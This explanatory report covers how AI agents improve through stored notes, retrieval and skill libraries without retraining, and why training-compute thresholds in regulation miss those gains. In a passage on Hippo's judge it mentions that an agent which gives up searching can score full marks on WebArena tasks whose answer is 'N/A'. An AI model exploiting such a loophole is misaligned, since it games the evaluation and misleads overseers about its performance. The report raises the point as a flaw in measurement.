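# AI capability gained from memory and retrieval without weight updates

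## How an agent can improve while its model stays the same

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The program gives the model a task as text, carries out the action the model's reply calls for (opening a file, filling in a form, searching a database), feeds back the result, and repeats this until the task is finished. Developers can improve an agent by training its model further, or they can leave the model unchanged and have the agent store material between tasks, such as documents, lessons from past mistakes, and procedures that worked. Commercial agents now routinely store such material. Improvement without further training matters for regulation because laws that single out powerful AI models mostly identify them by the computation used to train them.

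An agent that files insurance claims might have to sort scanned papers from clinics, copy the details into the insurer's system and submit the claim. Wisedocs' *Agentic Document Verification with Claude Managed Agents*, a May 2026 post from a company that processes medical claims, gives a real example of a sorting problem. The company files the CMS1500, a standard healthcare claim form, under finance because it contains billing information, but many models put it under forms at first. This is the company's own rule, so the agent can't rely on general knowledge and has to get the rule from somewhere.

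### Weights, context and notes

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern. During training, a computer repeatedly runs large amounts of text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. When training ends, the developer normally freezes the weights and puts the model into use. Using the model also takes computation, known as run-time compute or inference compute, but this doesn't change the weights. The agent can file ten thousand claims and its model will be the same as when it started.

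The input does change from one use to the next. Everything a model takes into account has to fit in its context window, the stretch of text that holds the instructions, the documents at hand and the conversation so far. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers build agents, describe the window as finite and costly to fill, and note that models tend to miss material in the middle of a long input. If a clerk corrects the agent about the CMS1500 on Monday, the correction disappears along with Monday's window. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents with frozen models, says that an agent that solves a hard request today "starts from zero when it recurs tomorrow".

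External memory is the usual remedy. After the correction, the agent writes a note to a file outside the model, such as "this insurer files the CMS1500 under finance". When the next claim arrives, software searches the stored notes for anything relevant and copies it into the context window, a step called retrieval. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, which announced the product Wisedocs used, describes memories as ordinary files that developers can export, edit, roll back to an earlier version or share among several agents. A log records which agent and session each memory came from. People at Wisedocs regularly review the agents' list of edge cases and correct mistakes so that one wrong note doesn't spread.

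The harness is the software that runs the loop, searches the notes, connects the tools, and enforces permissions. A skill is a stored procedure, either instructions or code, that the agent can reuse, and a skill library is a collection of skills.

Retrieval is older and simpler than memory. The standard version, retrieval-augmented generation, fetches passages from a fixed collection to help with a single answer; *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) calls it stateless and read-only. An agent's memory persists and changes. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of the field, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish memory by the decisions it requires about what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete. Some systems also merge and reorganise their notes between tasks, which is called consolidation. The insurer's manual on a shared drive is material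 for retrieval, while the agent's own notebook is memory, which grows as the agent works.

### The agent as a pair

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, describe the state of an agent at time t as a pair, (θ, M_t), where θ is the model's frozen weights and M_t is the contents of memory after t tasks. For each task, the agent retrieves some items from M_t, the model produces an answer with those items in its context, and the agent receives some kind of feedback and revises its memory, which becomes M_{t+1}. Wu and colleagues give practical reasons for leaving θ unchanged: retraining is often too expensive, many models belong to companies that don't release the weights, and an update that fixes one thing can easily break another.

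To see how M_t gets into behaviour, one needs a formula for what the agent does. Wang (2025), in *Memento 2*, a theoretical paper on agents that improve through memory, supplies it:

π(a | s, M_t) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M_t) · p_LLM(a | s, c)

Here s is the situation, say a claim with a CMS1500 in it, and a is an action the agent might take, such as filing the form under finance. The letter c stands for one stored item, which Wang calls a case. μ(c | s, M_t) is the probability that the agent retrieves item c, given the situation and the contents of memory. p_LLM(a | s, c) is the probability that the model takes action a given the situation and that item, which depends on the model's weights θ. Σ_c adds up the products of these two probabilities over all the stored items. The result, π, is the agent's policy, meaning the overall probability that it takes action a. It is an average of the model's probabilities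 of taking that action with each stored item, weighted by how likely the agent is to retrieve that item.

Wang adds one item to the memory, a "void case", which stands for finding nothing useful. When the agent retrieves it, the model works from its weights alone. In the simplest version, each real note gets a score for how closely it resembles the present situation, and the void case gets a constant score. The chance of retrieving any item is its score divided by the total of all scores.

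Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model files the CMS1500 correctly 20% of the time without a note and 95% of the time with the right one. On the first morning the memory is empty except for the void case, so π is 0.20. The clerk's correction then adds one note. Say it scores 9 for similarity against 1 for the void case, so the agent retrieves it nine times in ten. Now π is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 0.88. p_LLM hasn't changed, and the model would have got the form right 95% of the time on the first morning too if someone had shown it the note. The difference is that μ can now retrieve that note. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which turns Wang's theory into a working system, starts from the premise that with θ fixed, all adaptation has to come through the input.

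The same arithmetic shows the limits of memory. Suppose the next document is a kind of invoice the agent has never seen. The CMS1500 note might score 0.1 against the void case's 1, so the agent rarely retrieves it, and the note doesn't help when it does. The agent performs about as it did on the first morning. If instead the clerk was wrong, and the note lowers the model's chance of filing the form correctly to 5%, π falls to about 0.07, which is worse than having no memory. Wang proves that, under idealised assumptions, the policy approaches the best possible one as stored cases cover the range of situations more densely. The result depends on that coverage. A claims office sees the same document types every week, so its agent soon has a note close to most of them, but an agent whose problems are new each time may never reach that coverage.

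*Learning on the Job* provides small-scale empirical evidence for this. Its agents distil each episode into plain-language rules and retrieve them later. Agents with and without this memory perform equally well on the first trial, but after that the success rate rises with memory and stays flat without it. This held for both Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model also beat its own no-memory score when it used the memory built by the other, which is hard to explain unless much of the gain comes from the stored memory, M_t. However, the study covers recurring requests, where the formula predicts a gain.

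Some weights can still change in a system whose model is called "frozen". Wang notes that developers may still update the model's weights, but much less often than the memory. The retrieval rule μ can also have its own weights. *Memento-Skills* trains a separate retrieval model to pick the right skill for a task, while the language model that does the task stays fixed.

### Capability in the weights and outside them

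Zhou and colleagues describe the recent history of agents as a shift in focus from the model to what surrounds it. At first, developers treated capability as a property of the weights and improved a system largely by modifying or replacing its model. Then they found they could get a lot from the same model by changing what went into its context window. Much of the effort now goes into the harness, which includes memory stores, skills and tools. Each layer adds to the earlier ones without replacing them.

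On this view, the developer has to choose where to store each ability. General skills such as understanding language or common-sense inference change slowly and are needed everywhere, so they belong in the weights, where the model can use them without a lookup. Frequently changing facts and procedures are better stored outside the weights. To correct a single fact in the weights, such as the name of a head of state, a developer has to retrain or edit the model and risk side effects, while correcting a file takes a moment and leaves a record. However, each lookup takes time, and each retrieved note takes up room in the context window. The boundary between what belongs inside and outside the model also shifts, because a better model can make part of the harness unnecessary.

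This division complicates measurement. Zhou and colleagues point out that most benchmarks report how many tasks an agent completes, so a gain from better memory raises the score without showing where the gain came from. The commercial figures have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that memory cut first-pass errors by 97% for agents at the Japanese company Rakuten and sped up document verification at Wisedocs by 30%. Wisedocs' own post reports that human auditors working with the agent were 50% faster and caught 30% more mistakes than human auditors working alone, but this measures the effect of the whole agent, not just its notes. Neither Anthropic's page nor Wisedocs' post describes a reset control, in which the same agent repeats the same tasks with its memory wiped before each one. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from memory.

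### Longer thinking and retraining

Two other kinds of improvement are easy to confuse with memory. One is longer thinking. Many current models can reason at greater length or try several solutions before they answer, and they often do better for it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) calls the improvement from this extra run-time compute "inference gain". The claims agent could reason about the CMS1500 for ten minutes and perhaps arrive at the right folder. But the reasoning is lost when the task ends, so the next CMS1500 takes another ten minutes unless the agent has saved the result in memory. In practice the two work together, since an agent can think hard once, store the conclusion and look it up quickly from then on.

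The other is continual learning in the strict sense, where developers keep training the model on new experience and its weights, θ, change. Han and colleagues, like much of the literature, blur this distinction by using the term "parametric memory" for edited weights and adapters (small sets of extra weights trained on top of a model) as well as temporary caches inside a running model. Changing weights or training an adapter counts as training, while using external memory does not.

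How far memory and retrieval can replace weight updates is an open research question. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested prompt-based methods, further training and context compression under a single protocol in which new domains arrived and facts went out of date. No one approach suited every kind of change. Some adaptation required changing the weights, while an external scaffold was enough for some. The approaches can also be combined, and an agent might well keep its notes while receiving new weights every few months. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, can improve how an agent uses the experience it has stored.

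### Why lawmakers count training compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places extra duties on a model or its developer. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to set the model's weights, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 53,000 chip-weeks. The paper argues that compute is a useful measure because it is a single number that is easy to calculate. Developers can estimate it before training starts and know it before release, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing anything secret. Its most important advantage is that it tracks capability, since models trained with more compute have tended, fairly regularly,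 to make smaller prediction errors and do better on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler still call compute a crude proxy for risk, good for deciding which models to examine more closely but not precise enough to decide what should happen to them next.

They also argue that such a threshold is hard to dodge, because with a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who spends less compute gets a less capable model. That argument is about the weights, θ. The training compute total stops rising when training ends, before the claims agent has written its first note, so it is the same after a million claims as after one. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of governance after training, finds that existing thresholds do not address run-time use of any kind. This leaves open whether a count of training FLOP can register growth in M_t at all and, if it can't, how much capability it misses.

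## Looking up stored documents instead of learning them in training

The longest line of evidence on how much of a model's capability can come from outside its weights is research on retrieving documents, such as encyclopedia articles, textbooks or company files. Researchers can enlarge the document collection while keeping everything else fixed, and measure how much training the larger collection replaces.

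### How a lookup works

Suppose the claims agent's insurer has a 400-page manual. Software first cuts the manual into passages of a few hundred words. A small neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. This happens once, and the stored vectors form an index. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the software scores each passage by the inner product of the two vectors:

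score(q, p_i) = q · p_i = q_1 p_i1 + q_2 p_i2 + … + q_h p_ih

Here q is the question's vector, p_i is the vector of passage i, and h is the length of each vector. The software takes the k passages with the highest scores and copies their text into the context window along with the question.

In an example with invented vectors, the question "Where do we file the CMS1500?" is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). A passage with the filing rule is (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), so it scores 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.94. A passage explaining the boxes on the CMS1500 is (0.9, 0.0, 0.1) and scores 0.85. The staff holiday rota is (0.0, 0.9, 0.1) and scores 0.13. If k is 2, the model gets the filing rule and the explanation of the boxes. Because the score measures resemblance, it can select a passage like the second, which is about the right form but doesn't answer the question.

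Real collections are much larger. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes CompactDS, a collection of 380 billion words split into 1.9 billion passages, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers. The full vectors would take up 5.4 terabytes of memory, so the system searches a compressed index first and then re-scores the best candidates with a larger encoder.

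BM25, an older method that needs no vectors, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. It gives rare words more weight, so "CMS1500" counts for far more than "file".

### The early experiments, 2019 to 2024

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, attached a store to a language model with 247 million parameters. Their method, kNN-LM, works on single words. For every word in a body of text, the store holds that word and a vector for the text before it. To predict the next word, the system finds the stored contexts nearest to the present one, tallies the words that followed them, and mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

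p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next word, and λ is the weight on the store. The model had trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia (a token is a word or part of one), and the store covered about 3 billion. Adding the store cut perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 19.59 to 13.73. This was better than the 15.17 that the same kind of model reached by training on all 3 billion tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues gave no FLOP totals, but they note that filling the store takes a single pass through the text without adjusting weights, which is a fraction of the computation needed to train on that text once.

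Some of the benefit of kNN-LM had little to do with lookup. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) studied a store that held only the model's own training text, and recovered 55% of the gain without retrieval by combining two of the model's internal representations.

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) describes RETRO, a system that gives a 7.5-billion-parameter model a database of 1.75 trillion tokens. RETRO fetches text similar to each 64-token chunk of its input and feeds it into the model through extra layers. On most parts of the Pile, a varied collection of test texts, it predicted text better than Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion. The researchers put the gain at roughly that of a model with ten times the parameters, a comparison that doesn't cover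 total training compute. The extra layers need training, so RETRO isn't a purely frozen model. A developer can add them to a finished model by training under 10% of the weights on 3% as many text sequences as the original training used. The database can then grow without further training, and predictions kept improving as it grew from 4 billion tokens to 1.7 trillion.

Part of RETRO's advantage came from being able to copy test text that was also in its database. It still had an advantage on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after the researchers collected their data. On the Pile's mathematics section, RETRO did no better than a similar model without retrieval.

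Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, dropped the extra layers and put the three best passages into the input of ordinary models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Their collection, MassiveDS, holds 1.4 trillion tokens. They estimate that training takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Indexing takes about 2ND, because the encoder processes each token once without updating its weights, and N is small because their encoder has only 177 million parameters. By these formulas, indexing all of MassiveDS takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, while training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text would take about 6 × 10^22, or 120 times as much. Even if a regulator counted the indexing as training, it would amount to about 0.005% of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

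Models with retrieval did better than models without it for the same total of training and indexing compute. On two benchmarks of factual questions, a 1-billion-parameter model with 100 billion tokens to search matched a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family. The compute totals exclude run-time compute, which retrieval increases for every question because of the search and the longer input.

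### Facts and reasoning

The gains in MassiveDS were uneven. Llama-2 7B rose from 64.1% to 77.0% on TriviaQA (trivia questions), but only from 45.8% to 49.3% on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) found that kNN-LMs failed on questions that require combining several pieces of information, even when retrieval was perfect. Around 2024 it was reasonable to conclude that retrieval supplies facts but does little to improve reasoning.

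Later work keeps the first half of that conclusion and weakens the second. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, let models search the same data they had trained on. On MMLU this was worth about five times the training compute on average, but under three times for their largest model, which had 78 billion parameters. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a publicly available model, with these results:

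| Benchmark | Content | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 1.5% | 74.0% |
| MMLU | Exam questions, many subjects | 71.6% | 77.7% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 30.6% | 34.8% |

Retrieval helped far more on SimpleQA than on the other benchmarks, but it helped on those too. Within MMLU, it matched a larger increase in training compute in science and mathematics than in the humanities, which would be surprising if retrieval only supplied facts. Fang and colleagues suggest that scientific and mathematical material may be harder to learn in training, or that the extra text gives the model more to process before it answers. Copying explains some of the mathematics result, since 32% of MATH-500 appeared in the collections, but a sizeable gain remained after the researchers removed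 overlapping documents.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the earlier disappointing results to poor document collections. With their collection, CompactDS, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 39.8% to 53.1% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama rose from 57.8% to 65.4%. On GPQA, whose questions are designed to be hard to answer with a web search, the larger model got slightly worse in physics, biology and chemistry.

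Plausibly, many "reasoning" questions also depend on a theorem or definition the model can't readily recall, and retrieval helps with that part. If so, the pattern is similar to the one for an agent's own notes, with questions that somebody has already answered in writing corresponding to recurring tasks and problems that nobody has written up corresponding to new ones.

### How much a bigger collection helps

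As MassiveDS grew, Shao and colleagues saw no sign that improvements in models' text prediction were saturating, and the models' scores on factual questions also kept rising. In contrast, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* that a document collection of one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and gave them collections of up to 20 tokens per parameter. For a 7-billion-parameter model, one token per parameter would be 7 billion tokens, not much more than Wikipedia.

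These were small models, and the main measure was the probability they gave to the right answer, so the figure may not hold for larger models or other measures. But some of Shao and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. With Wikipedia alone, Llama-2 7B scored 34.6% on Natural Questions, the same as with all of MassiveDS, and achieved about two thirds of the gain that MassiveDS gave on TriviaQA. The answers to Natural Questions come from Wikipedia, which favours this result, but it still suggests that having the right documents matters more than having many.

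Retrieval can also help when the documents are not new to the model. Singh and colleagues found that 72–92% of the gain from retrieval remained when the collection held only text from the model's own training data. Much of the gain therefore comes from access to information the model was trained on but did not retain.

A larger collection can also make results worse. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 500 questions about a fictional company as the collection of its files grew from 1,144 documents to 511,959. The smallest collection already held every document needed for an answer, so growth added only clutter. BM25's score fell from 74.7 to 50.5 and vector search's from 58.1 to 29.9. Results with MassiveDS improved with size because its new documents contained new answers. A real company archive presumably gains both answers and clutter as it grows.

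### Searching in several steps

In the examples so far, the system ran one query per question, retrieved a fixed number of passages and gave one answer. An agent can read the first results, reword its query, open a promising document and search again. Wang and colleagues compared single lookups with agent search on 150 of their questions, using the same model throughout. One agent browsed folders, searched for exact strings and opened files, while another used BM25 as its search tool.

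| Method | Score, 1,144 documents | Score, 511,959 documents | Tokens per question, largest collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single BM25 lookup | 81.3 | 54.8 | 5,800 |
| Agent browsing files | 87.1 | 36.9 | 895,000 |
| Agent with BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 | 101,000 |

The browsing agent did well in a small archive but poorly in a large one, where it found at least one relevant document for only 39% of questions. The agent with BM25 did best at both sizes, but in the large archive it used about 17 times as many tokens as a single lookup. This approach combines retrieval with the longer thinking described in the previous section, so it needs more compute at run time.

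An agent can also search live sources such as the web, which can hold newer material than either the model's training data or a stored collection. This was no advantage in Lyu and colleagues' tests, which used exam questions that don't depend on recent news. Google Search raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 48.3% to 51.3%, while CompactDS raised it to 55.1%. Google Search did worse partly because many web pages blocked access or failed to load. Search-o1, an agent that searches the web in several steps, scored 63.6% on a subset of GPQA, and the same underlying model scored 63.1% with a single lookup in CompactDS. For tasks that do depend on recent news, a stored collection won't help until it is updated.

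### Where lookups fail

The position paper *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) distinguishes four reasons why existing information may not help a model: the system can't reach it, distorts it in storage, fails to select it, or delivers it to a model that doesn't use it.

Distortion in stored documents is easy to overlook. Fang and colleagues compared two copies of Wikipedia from June 2025. The score on SimpleQA was 59.1% with a standard copy and 69.0% with their own, which kept more of the tables and information boxes.

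Choosing the right passages is a larger problem. Lyu and colleagues used the correct answer to each question to pick the three most helpful passages from the 100 that their system ranked highest. Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from 63.0% with ordinary retrieval to 71.2%, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter model's average without retrieval. This is an upper bound, since a real system wouldn't have the answer, but it means that useful passages were often in the collection and ranked too low. Shao and colleagues give an example of an unhelpful passage that can rank above them. When they searched for when the Eagles last won the Super Bowl, one result contained only the sentence "Eagles won the Super Bowl," with no date.

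Passages that look right but aren't can do more damage. Wang and colleagues' archive included 326 documents on the right subject but with the wrong version, date or decision. Vector search tends to retrieve these because a superseded policy is nearly identical to the current one. BM25 performed better, helped by the exact names and terms in the company questions. Models may also ignore the passages they are given. In Fang and colleagues' tests, adding retrieval changed 28% of a model's MMLU answers, while roughly doubling its size changed 40%. They concluded that where retrieval didn't help, the model was more often ignoring the passages than being misled by them.

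Questions that draw on many documents are hard for any method that fetches only a few passages. Even in Wang and colleagues' smallest archive, BM25's top five results included at least one needed passage for 94.7% of answerable questions, but all the needed passages for only 56.4%. An agent can keep searching, and in an archive of about 43,000 documents, the file-browsing agent scored 56 on questions that asked for everything on a subject, against 27 for a single BM25 lookup. It was also more likely to give an unsupported answer when the archive didn't contain the information needed.

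Some developers try to connect the documents in advance by having a language model read the whole collection and build a graph of the people, things and relations in it. Wang and colleagues found that this took many tokens and was not very effective. They estimate that LightRAG, one such system, would need about 102 billion tokens to index the full archive. HippoRAG 2, which needs fewer tokens, scored 41.0 on a quarter of the archive, where BM25 scored 55.2 without using a language model for indexing.

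## Learning from experience by writing notes and skills

An agent that learns from its own work has to write its notes before it can look them up. This is harder than searching an existing manual because the agent has to work out which part of a long attempt caused a failure, then word the lesson so that it helps with similar tasks.

### The read-write loop

*Memento-Skills*, released in March 2026, runs this process as a loop of five steps: observe, read, act, get feedback and write. Its notes are skills, each stored as a folder with a text file that describes a procedure, plus any prompts and scripts the procedure needs. The agent starts with five basic skills, such as searching the web and running terminal commands, and an empty list of general tips.

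When a task arrives, the agent combines it with the tips collected so far. A retrieval model called the router then selects the skill that fits best, and if nothing in the library fits, the system can write a new one. The frozen model follows the skill, often over many steps, and gives an answer. A language model acting as judge compares the answer with the correct one and explains its verdict.

Then comes the write step. The system first updates the skill's utility score, which is simply its success rate:

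U(c) = n_succ(c) / (n_succ(c) + n_fail(c))

Here n_succ(c) and n_fail(c) are the numbers of tasks on which skill c has succeeded and failed. An unused skill starts at 0.5. If the answer was right, the agent moves on to the next task. If it was wrong, the system adds a general tip to the list. A language model also reads the full record of the attempt and the judge's explanation, and picks the one skill most responsible for the error.

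The system normally edits that skill's files to guard against the error, while trying to keep the skill general. But if the skill has been used a minimum number of times and its utility is below a set threshold, small repairs probably won't be enough, so the system rebuilds the skill around a different approach or writes a new one.

An edit that fixes one task can break others, so the system also runs a unit test. It makes up a test case, runs it through the edited skill and has the judge mark the result. If the skill fails, the system restores the old version. The agent then tries the original task again, and the write step can repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

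A search method that finds documents well can be poor at selecting skills. BM25, the word-matching method that did well in a large company archive, put the right skill first for only 32% of 140 test requests, compared with 54% for ordinary vector search. Many skills share a vocabulary but do different things. Training the router, which selects the skill, on made-up requests, including some that were in a skill's field but called for another tool, raised the figure to 60%. The training made little difference on complete tasks, where the agent succeeded 80% of the time with the trained router, 79% with ordinary vector search and 50% with BM25.

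### A failed task, step by step

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the claims agent has a skill for reading billing forms. The skill has succeeded on seven of eight tasks, so its utility is 7/8, or about 0.88. A new task is to find the total charge on a claim with a two-page form. The router selects the billing-form skill. The model opens the file, reads the total on the first page and answers $420. The judge has the correct answer, $655, and marks the reply wrong because it leaves out the charges on the second page.

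The billing-form skill's utility falls to 7/9, or 0.78, and the system adds a tip to check whether a document continues on another page. The agent had used one skill to open the file and the billing-form skill to read the form. The record shows that the first skill returned both pages, so the system attributes the error to the billing-form skill. Because that skill's utility is well above the threshold of, say, 0.5, the system edits it to add an instruction to count the pages and sum the charges on all of them. The system then creates a three-page form with known charges, and the edited skill gets the total right. The agent retries the original claim and answers $655.

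If the skill had succeeded on only two of its nine tasks, its utility would have been 0.22, and the system would have written a new skill, perhaps a script that extracts every line of charges from every page.

### Results on two benchmarks

*Memento-Skills* tested its agent on two question sets, with Gemini 3.1 Flash as the frozen model. GAIA contains practical questions that require several steps and tools such as a web browser. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions in eight academic subjects. The agent learned on one part of each set and then answered questions from the other.

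| | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for learning | 100 | 788 |
| Questions for testing | 65 | 342 |
| Test score without skill improvement | 52.3% | 17.9% |
| Test score with skill improvement | 66.0% | 38.7% |
| Skills after learning, from 5 at the start | 41 | 235 |

The baseline agent, which got the lower scores, also has memory. It retrieves skills, carries them out and collects feedback, but it never identifies which skill caused a failure and never rewrites or creates a skill. The results therefore measure the gain from improving skills and don't show how much an agent gains from having memory at all. The difference on GAIA is also only about nine questions.

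The test questions were new in both benchmarks, but those in Humanity's Last Exam came from subjects the agent had practised. The agent often reused a skill refined on one biology question for new biology questions, and its score more than doubled. GAIA's questions have little in common with one another, and during the test the agent never used most of the skills it had improved in practice. Its gain on GAIA presumably came from a few skills with broad uses.

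This fits Wang's theory, which sets an upper limit on how far an agent with memory can fall short of the best possible one:

performance gap ≤ [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × [ε_LLM(r_M) + δ_M]

R_max is the largest reward the agent can get in one step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The coverage radius r_M is how far a situation can be from the nearest item in memory. ε_LLM(r_M) is the error the model makes when it applies a stored item to a situation that far away, and δ_M is the error from retrieving the wrong item. A new skill can shrink r_M only if it is close to situations that will actually come up. A memory built from a hundred assorted GAIA questions has few items close to the next 65.

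Scores on the learning questions rose much higher. On GAIA they went from 65.1% on the first attempt to 91.6% by the third round, and on Humanity's Last Exam from 30.8% to 54.5%. But the later scores come from repeat attempts at the same questions, after a judge with the correct answers had explained the errors, so they don't show how well the system would do on new tasks.

The judge's access to correct answers also limits what the published scores show about real use. They measure how well the loop works with reliable marking, which an agent at work would often lack. A claims office, for example, doesn't know the right total for a claim until somebody has worked it out. A clerk might correct a wrong total, or the insurer's system might reject the claim, but the error might also never be caught. In *Memento-Skills* a lenient judge would do lasting harm, because passing a wrong answer raises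 the utility of the faulty skill and leaves its files unchanged.

### Earlier agents and rival designs

The idea of learning through stored text is a few years old. Voyager (2023), an agent that played Minecraft, saved programs that worked and reused them as skills. Reflexion (2023) stored an agent's reflections on feedback for its next attempts, and ExpeL (2024) could revise or remove the insights it had stored, according to *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The theory behind *Memento-Skills* dealt with cases, which are plain records of a past situation, the agent's action and the reward. The model has to work out the lesson each time it reads a case, whereas a skill has the lesson written down, and the system can correct it.

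Microsoft's *SkillOpt* trains a skill file much as developers train weights. A frozen model works through a batch of practice tasks using the current file. A second model reads the records of these attempts and proposes small additions, deletions and replacements, up to a fixed number per step. The system then tests the edited file on separate validation tasks and adopts it only if it scores higher than the current one. It keeps a list of rejected edits and later shows them to the second model as examples of what didn't work.

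This is a much stricter check than the single made-up test case in *Memento-Skills*, and most proposed edits fail it. In six case studies, the finished files contained one to four accepted edits and had a median length of about 920 tokens, or less than two pages. The drawback of this strictness is that the developer needs a supply of tasks that a program can score.

Microsoft tested SkillOpt on six benchmarks with seven target models, from GPT-5.5 down to Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with public weights. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 58.8 without a skill file to 82.3 with one. The gains were largest on tasks with a fixed procedure. Its score rose from 41.8 to 80.7 on spreadsheet problems and from 33.1 to 72.1 on OfficeQA. A single accepted edit produced the whole 39-point gain on OfficeQA. That edit more plausibly corrected a procedural mistake the model kept making than gave it that much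 new ability.

The files also work outside the setting that produced them. Microsoft trained a spreadsheet skill in Codex and moved it to Claude Code, another harness for coding agents. The skill raised the score there from 22.1 to 81.8, slightly more than a skill trained in Claude Code itself did. This test changed the harness but kept the same kind of task. Microsoft also reports gains on a related mathematics benchmark, which is a modest step towards transfer to new tasks.

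GPT-5.4-mini averaged 64.3 on these benchmarks with a skill file, which is a short text file, while the larger GPT-5.4 averaged 59.7 without one. Microsoft takes this to mean that a skill file can approximate gains that used to require a larger model. The larger model would presumably improve with a skill file too, so the result doesn't mean the two models are equally capable.

### Comparing several attempts at the same task

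In *Hippo*, the agent attempts each learning task eight times with the same notes. One attempt is weak evidence, because a good plan can fail through a slip and a bad one can succeed by luck. A judge reads every attempt and flags those that failed or that succeeded through faulty reasoning.

A language model then compares the attempts. If all eight succeeded for the right reasons, the memory stays unchanged. If most succeeded, the model turns the errors in the failed attempts into warnings. If half succeeded, it records both a strategy that works and a mistake to avoid. If only a few succeeded, it looks for the decisions that distinguished them from the failures. If every attempt failed, it may record only the patterns of failure documented in the judge's diagnoses and reflections.

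In one of the tasks, the agent had to create a private project on GitLab, a website for sharing code, and add two people to it. It succeeded in only one of eight attempts. In the others, it tended to follow a link labelled "Invite team members", which leads to a help page. Comparing the attempts produced a note explaining that the link leads to documentation and describing how to add members. On four similar tasks, the agent failed all eight attempts without memory and succeeded on all eight with the new note.

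Song and colleagues ran larger tests on WebArena, which has tasks on working copies of websites, and SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems from real projects. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the frozen model, Hippo raised the success rate from 64.2% to 72.9% on WebArena and from 81.5% to 88.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Three other models, all with lower starting scores, gained between 7 and 9 points on each benchmark.

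On SWE-bench Verified, Hippo's judge had to estimate from the record of each attempt whether it had succeeded, so the gain there is better evidence for ordinary work than a score that relies on an answer key. Even a correct outcome can mislead, because some WebArena tasks have "N/A" as the right answer, and an agent that gave up searching could get full marks. When the researchers replaced Hippo's judge with plain success and failure labels, such attempts entered memory as good examples, and success rates fell by 1.8% to 8.5%, depending on the website.

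Notes helped much more when the agent had succeeded more often while learning. Notes from WebArena tasks where most attempts had succeeded raised later success by 23 points on the tasks that received them. The gain was 13 points where most attempts had failed, and only 3.3 points where all had failed. This kind of memory seems much better at making an occasional success reliable than at getting a model to do something it has never managed.

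Retries could also explain gains like these. On four of the WebArena sites, the agent without memory succeeded on 64.3% of single attempts, but it solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Song and colleagues argue that a memory system should beat simple retries that receive the same feedback. That is a demanding standard, but retries are useful only if something shows which attempt was right, and the agent has to run them again on every task.

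Microsoft's *EvoLib* learns without correct answers or other outside feedback. From its attempts, it stores skills distilled from solutions that seem to work and insights from apparent mistakes. Each entry's weight depends on how much it helps with the current task and how much it contributes to useful later entries. A general method that leads to several good skills can therefore outrank a trick that solved one problem. Microsoft reports that EvoLib outperformed leading memory systems in mathematics, coding and long interactive tasks, and kept its advantage when researchers shuffled the task order.

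### Why notes need consolidation

An agent that keeps adding notes may eventually perform worse than one without notes. Song and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with different memory systems on a sequence of 450 software tasks. At intervals, they tested each system on the first 50 tasks and on 50 tasks outside the sequence. Two of the systems were Agent Workflow Memory, which stores recurring routines, and ReasoningBank, which stores reasoning strategies. With either one, the agent did better at first than it did without memory, but later did worse. It fell behind sooner on the unseen tasks.

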